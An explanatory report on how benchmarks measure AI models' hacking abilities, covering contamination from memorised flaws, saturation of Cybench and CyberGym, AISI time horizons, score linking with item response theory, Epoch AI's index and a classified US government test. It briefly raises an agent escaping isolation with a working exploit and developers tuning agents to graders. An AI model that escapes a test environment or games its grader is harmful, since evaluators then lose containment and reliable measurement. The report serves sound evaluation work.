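Testers could separate them with matched flaws and a second model. Suppose the training data of the model under test end in April 2026. The testers collect flaws that became public between January and March, which the model may have read about, and others from between July and September, which it cannot have. They date each flaw by the first public bug report, fix or description, not by its CVE number. They pair each older flaw with a newer one from the same project and of the same weakness type, such as two SQL injection flaws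 in the same online shop. They then give the same pairs to a model of similar ability whose training data end in December 2025, before any of the flaws became public.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Model | Flaws | Older flaws | Newer flaws | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | All | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model under test | Matched pairs | 60% | 46% | 14 points |
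| Comparison model | Matched pairs | 55% | 51% | 4 points |

Matching reduces the fall from 20 points to 14, so the change in mix accounts for about 6. The comparison model cannot have memorized any of the answers, yet its score still falls by 4 points, which suggests that the newer flaws are slightly harder. The remaining 10 points are the estimated effect of memorization. Familiarity with the project's code should largely cancel out, since both flaws in a pair come from the same project.

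The calculation assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That assumption would fail if the comparison model were so weak that it scored almost zero on both groups. The method also needs many flaws. If the two flaws in a pair give different results 30% of the time, testers need about 230 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in one model's score. They need up to twice as many to detect a ten-point difference between two models' falls.

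LiveCVEBench is badly suited to this comparison because it was designed for variety. With 190 tasks from 153 projects, it can contain at most 37 pairs from the same project. CyberGym has 564 tasks from only ten projects, which would make matching much easier, but all of its original flaws were public by 2025, so it would need a steady supply of new flaws from the same projects. A set that covers few kinds of software can therefore be better for measuring contamination than a varied one.

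### Newer tasks and secret tasks

Newer tasks can correct for both drift and memory, but not for long. Once builders publish a task, the next model's developer may train on it, deliberately or not. A model that can search the web may find the answer even sooner. New tasks also reflect the flaws that attackers use only if builders choose them for that purpose, since nearly all new CVEs are not known to have been exploited.

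Some testers keep their tasks secret instead. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of simulated attacks on organisations, which some AI developers already use. Irregular studies real incidents, works out which decisions the attackers faced, and creates a new network that presents an agent with similar ones. The simulated organisations have internal wikis, outdated systems and employees who respond to attempts to deceive them. In some scenarios the agent has to extract a password from a recording of a meeting. Irregular builds the layouts and sequences of decisions from scratch rather than taking them from published contests, so a model cannot have read a solution.

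A set is only partly secret if its builders keep the test files private but use public CVEs, because the model can learn about those flaws elsewhere. Even a fully secret set ages, since its software and defences stay as they were when the builders finished. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because researchers outside Irregular cannot check whether a task has an unintended shortcut or whether its grader rejects valid attacks, both of which have happened in public sets.

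| Remedy | Change in disclosed flaws | Change in exploited flaws | Memory of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer public tasks | Corrects for it until the mix changes again | Corrects for it if builders choose exploited flaws | Prevents it until developers train on the tasks |
| Secret tasks | No effect | No effect | Prevents it while the answers stay secret |
| Reweighting scores on old tasks | Corrects for it if the set includes every important type | Same | No effect |

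A contaminated score may still be a fair measure of the danger from attacks on old flaws. A criminal who uses a model to attack an unpatched server benefits just as much if the model remembers a published exploit as if it works one out. But the same score would overstate the model's ability to attack flaws that became public last week. Testers can measure that ability only with flaws the model has not read about.

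Testers could get new, secret tasks by using flaws still under embargo, which the software's vendor has confirmed but not yet made public. AGENTCYBERRANGE did something similar with 18 flaws that its builders had found and reported themselves. However, an agent with a working exploit for an unpatched program could do real damage if it escaped from the test. Vendors would need to trust the testers to keep the agent isolated, and testers would have to run the model where the model's developer did not keep a record of the attack.

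## Comparing scores when models reach the ceiling or the tasks change

People compare scores from different dates to tell whether AI systems are getting better at hacking. This is easy with a fixed set because every model attempts the same flaws. But the scores stop being useful once the best models solve nearly all of them. Builders can add newer or harder flaws to tell the models apart again, but then a score of 60% from last year and one of 40% from this year come from different tests, and the drop may have nothing to do with the models.

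### Three score histories

The top scores on Cybench (the contest puzzles) and CyberGym (the crashes from Google's fuzzing service) were both below 20% at first. The table shows later scores by model, with each model's release month.

| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17.5% |
| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 89% |
| Cybench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 96% |
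| Cybench | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100% |
| Cybench | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100% |
| CyberGym | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 17.9% |
| CyberGym | GPT-5 with extended reasoning (August 2025) | 22.0% |
| CyberGym | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 67%, later 74% |
| CyberGym | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 83.1% |

The last four Cybench scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, as transcribed by hugobowne. Each score is the average success rate of a single attempt, based on 30 attempts per puzzle for the three earlier models and ten for Mythos Preview. AI World instead reports that Opus 4.6 reached about 100% only when it had 30 tries at each puzzle. By either account, the test had almost no room left to measure improvement by February 2026, 18 months after its release.

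Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles, which hugobowne attributes in *Section 3* to infrastructure constraints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 in 2024, so its score on the smaller set could be anywhere from 6% to 20%, depending on how many of those seven were among the five left out. This uncertainty hardly affects a rise to 100%, but it would make a rise of ten points hard to interpret.

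Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same score on Cybench, but Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws in ExploitGym. Anthropic, as quoted by kenhuangus, said Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

A model's lead on CyberGym can depend heavily on one older result. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) gives Mythos Preview a 16-point lead over Opus 4.6, based on Anthropic's figures of 83% and 67%. Epoch AI later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74% to match a note on the public leaderboard, which cuts the lead to about nine points. A single setting can also change a score substantially. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 reproduced 7.7% of the flaws without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it.

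depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that several companies now claim more than 90% on CyberGym, but does not name them. depthfirst is a security company that builds its own tests, so it has some interest in declaring the public one finished.

CVE-Bench scores do not form one continuous record, because testers have run the benchmark in different ways. Its builders tested agents on all 40 web vulnerabilities, with and without descriptions, and counted the best of five attempts. They later corrected the grading. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 tasks without descriptions or source code and reports the average over single attempts. A model that can solve eight of the 40 tasks could score anywhere from 6% to 24% on OpenAI's 34, depending on which six were left out.

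Fan and colleagues show how much the other choices matter. They ran the model Kimi-K2.5 on the 40 tasks of version 2.1:

| Setting | One attempt, on average | Any of 16 attempts | Up to 16 attempts, with the agent rewritten after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| One-day | 26.1% | 37.5% | 45.0% |

The highest score is about two and a half times the lowest, for the same model and the same flaws. The 13% from CVE-Bench's first zero-day results and the 45.0% come from different settings, numbers of attempts and agents, as well as different models. A fairer comparison keeps the agent the same. The team of specialist agents that scored 13% with GPT-4o solved 35.0% with Kimi-K2.5 in the zero-day setting, within four attempts instead of five. The grading was also stricter by then, so the real improvement may be larger than 22 points.

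### Why scores stop rising before 100%

A test becomes saturated when its remaining failures no longer provide much information about the models. depthfirst examined CyberGym attempts that the grader had marked as failures and found several causes other than lack of skill. Some attempts failed because of limits in the testing software. In others, the crash report did not match the expected one, the agent had triggered a different flaw, or the description, the patch and the reference answer were inconsistent. depthfirst concludes that the difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better hacking.

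It does not give the number of failures from each cause, so readers cannot use it to work out the highest score a perfect agent would get. However, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of five percentage points. On CyberGym that is about 75 tasks, more than luck would normally produce even after allowing for the many tasks from the same projects. If the difference doesn't come from skill, it must come from something systematic, such as developers adapting their agent to the grader.

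Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague for an agent to identify the right flaw, and treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects the true maximum is lower. The instructions do not make clear that only the described flaw counts. Anthropic reports that leading models can crash the program in over 95% of tasks if crashes from any flaw are counted.

ExploitGym has a much lower ceiling because some of its tasks may be impossible. Its builders told Epoch AI privately that they expect 60% to 70% of the 898 flaws to be exploitable with the standard defences off. Epoch AI uses 65%, or about 584 flaws. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of the full set but 27% of those 584. A future model that scored 60% on ExploitGym might therefore have solved nearly every solvable task.

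Builders can delay saturation without replacing the flaws. They can withhold the descriptions, turn on the program's defences or give partial credit, as ExploitBench does. These changes make a set more informative, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The changes may also not delay saturation for long. On CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 already completed about two-thirds of the tasks without a description.

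Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Axios also reports a stronger claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said his company considered public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. That claim was too broad for general-purpose models, since Opus 4.6 scored no more than 74% on CyberGym a few months later. But Slater's agents had extra training and help from human experts, and such agents may reach a test's ceiling long before ordinary models do.

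### Time horizons without an upper end

AISI tries to avoid relying on percentages alone by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. It labels each task in one of its sets with the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the success rate is 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time horizon was 16 minutes.

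The method works only if the model fails some tasks. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. If a model's success rate is still 100% at 12 hours, the results do not show whether it would drop to 80% at, say, 15 hours or 150.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, when it estimates time horizons. It says that without this limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate them. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. In its tests on simulated networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that recent models would improve further with more.

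The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but it also means the score measures what a model can do on a small budget, and an attacker can use a larger one. AISI says its horizons understate what models can do, so the horizons are better for showing how fast models are improving than for estimating how dangerous a particular model is.

Even the rate at which the horizon grows is uncertain. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted, but AISI could not say by how much because its tasks were too short.

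### Linking old and new tasks

Two sets of scores are comparable only if they have something in common. Suppose model A scored 62% on last year's tasks and model B scored 43% on this year's. Model B may be worse, or the new tasks may be harder, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone.

Testers can also run model A on the new tasks. If it scores 27%, model B is ahead on the same tasks, and model A's fall from 62% to 27% shows how much harder the new tasks are, provided it had not memorised answers to the old ones. OpenAI collected this kind of evidence when it ran two models on both ExploitBench and its newer set of V8 flaws, although memorised answers may explain part of the drop in their scores.

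The testers can also estimate what model B would have scored on the old tasks. Adding the 35 points that model A lost would give 78%, but this method soon produces nonsense. If model B had scored 75% on the new tasks, it would give 110%. Item response theory, which people developed for school and psychological tests, avoids this by making success depend on the difference between ability and difficulty. In its simplest form, the probability of success is

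*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the difficulty of the task. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. Only the difference matters, so testers can choose any zero point. Rearranging the formula gives

θ − *b* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

To keep the example simple, suppose all tasks in a set are equally difficult, and give the old ones a difficulty of 0. The calculation then has four steps:

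1. Model A's 62% on the old tasks gives it an ability of ln(0.62 / 0.38), or 0.49.
2. Its 27% on the new tasks puts its ability 0.99 below their difficulty, which is therefore 0.49 + 0.99, or 1.48.
3. Model B's 43% on the new tasks puts its ability 0.28 below 1.48, at 1.20.
4. On the old tasks, model B would be expected to score 1 / (1 + e^−1.20), or 77%.

On the old tasks, the score improves from 62% to an expected 77%, even though the raw scores fall from 62% to 43%. If model B had scored 75% on the new tasks, the same steps would give an expected 93% on the old ones instead of an impossible 110%.

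This estimate is rough when the sets are small. If each set had 40 tasks and the three scores had independent sampling errors, the 95% range for model B's expected score on the old tasks would be about 52% to 91%. With 400 tasks in each set, it would be about 70% to 83%. Using several older models to link the sets would improve the estimate, since any single model may be unusually good or bad at the new tasks.

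Developers withdraw old models, so rerunning them is not always possible. Builders can instead carry some old tasks over into the new set. If model B solves more of these shared tasks than model A did, that is evidence of greater ability, and model B's results on the new tasks show how hard those tasks are. The shared tasks have to stay secret, because if model B has memorised their answers, it will seem more able than it is and the new tasks will seem harder than they are. Shared tasks also stop being useful for comparing scores across the two sets once newer models solve all of them.

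Testers can estimate the abilities of many models and the difficulties of many tasks together, even if some models skip some tasks, as long as shared models or tasks connect the sets of results. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) applied a version of this method to five hacking benchmarks, measuring a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to complete it. In June 2025 he estimated that the best models, given one attempt per task, had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person six minutes, and that this task length was doubling about every five months.

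All these methods fail at the ends of the scale. A score of 100% would give a model infinite ability, because the denominator of *P* / (1 − *P*) would be zero, and a score of 0% would give it infinitely low ability. Linking the two sets therefore requires models that solve some tasks and fail others in each set. A wrong estimate of the maximum possible score also distorts abilities near the top. Going from 83.1% to 90% on CyberGym is a gain of 0.60 on the ability scale if the maximum is 100%, but 0.95 if the maximum is 95%.

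The formula also represents each model's ability as a single number, while real models are often better at some types of flaw than at others. If the old set consists mostly of web flaws and the new one mostly of memory errors, model A's lower score on the new set may reflect a weakness on memory errors that model B does not share. The conversion between old and new scores would then be precise but would relate two different skills. Builders can reduce this problem by linking scores separately for each type of flaw, although that takes many more tasks.

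### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index in June 2026. It adapted the method behind its general index of AI capabilities, which puts models on a common scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. The hacking benchmarks include Cybench, CVE-Bench, AISI's simulated networks and a set of 405 Ethereum contracts that attackers had exploited.

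On this index, Mythos Preview, released in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The index helped settle a disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5. Saturated tests had caused part of the confusion, but some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI listed the early version and the April release separately on the index. Much of the April release's lead came from tests that were not yet saturated, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

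The seven-month figure therefore depends partly on how well those few tests represent hacking in general, and the interval is unlikely to cover the chance that all the benchmarks leave out the same skills. Most of them measure how well models exploit flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public test of finding flaws in source code, and was much less sure that Mythos Preview had made a large advance in that skill. The number of serious flaws that 21 organisations reported rose sharply after the model's release, but so did spending on looking for them.

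The scores in the index also differ in how they were measured and how well they are documented. Some come from single attempts, while one of OpenAI's tests counts the best of 12 attempts and another the best of 16. Epoch AI read several scores off published charts and could not confirm the details of a private test by the security company XBOW. It had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on AISI's Cooling Tower network because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

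Epoch AI handled changed tests more carefully. OpenAI had rebuilt its set of contest puzzles between two generations of models, so Epoch AI entered the old and new versions as separate tests. It also checked with Irregular that different developers' scores on CyScenarioBench, the private set of simulated attacks, were comparable. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0%, so the test could not rank one above the other, just as Cybench could not rank two models that both scored 100%.

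### Running a test that keeps changing

Benchmark builders who want a lasting record have to plan replacements before they need them. The best scores reached 100% on Cybench in 18 months and 83.1% on CyberGym in ten months. ExploitBench lasted less than four months after its paper appeared. A yearly update would have been too slow for ExploitBench and perhaps for CyberGym. Two updates a year would be a reasonable starting point, with an extra one if the top score approaches the estimated ceiling.

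If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI's figures suggest, it grows almost sixfold in a year. To stay difficult enough for 12 months, a new set would then need tasks about six times as long as those the best model can reliably complete. Even that may not be enough, because recent models have exceeded the trend. Experts need a long time to build such tasks and measure how long they take, which is probably why AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

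Each new edition should share some secret tasks with the previous one. When builders retire a task, they should publish it with its grader and the results of every model that attempted it. Outsiders can then look for mistakes like those in CVE-Bench's grading and, if they find any, recalculate the difficulty of the other tasks. Publishing retired tasks does not weaken the test, provided the next edition does not include them or close copies.

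A published score should come with enough detail for someone to repeat the run. Because "CVE-Bench, 20%" could refer to many different tests, the score needs a fuller label, such as "CVE-Bench 2.1, all 40 tasks, zero-day, any of 16 attempts", along with the agent's version and token limit. The model's version matters too, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. Irregular's dated snapshots for FrontierCyber already record most details of the test itself.

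The reruns need their own budget. Linking a 40-task edition with three older models and three attempts per task takes 360 runs. These would cost about $12,400 at the average cost of a GPT-5.5 attempt on ExploitGym, or about $73,000 at the cost of a Mythos Preview run on ExploitBench. Including some open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, would allow reruns even if a company withdraws its older models. The older models should also differ in ability, so that at least one is likely to score in the middle of the scale on both editions.

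### The US government's classified benchmark

A White House executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also addresses this problem. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Under a separate voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

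The deadline was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been completed on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The statement did not mention the benchmark, so it does not show whether the benchmark was also ready. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the government would show the framework only to participating companies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted in mid-August that the government had not announced when testing would begin, and that the framework reportedly excludes open models.

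Later that month, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Five Democratic senators had asked on 3 August for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

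Publishing detailed attack tests could help criminals, but keeping them secret, as Irregular does with its private set, prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. Campus Technology points out that customers will not know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how two models compared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision.

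Such a check would be especially useful when the NSA replaces its tasks, because the same score can then represent a different level of ability. Suppose the threshold were 50% on the old tasks in the example above. A model that scored exactly 50% on those tasks would score only about 19% on the new ones. If the agency kept the threshold at 50%, model B would fall below it with a score of 43%, although it would have scored about 77% on the old tasks.
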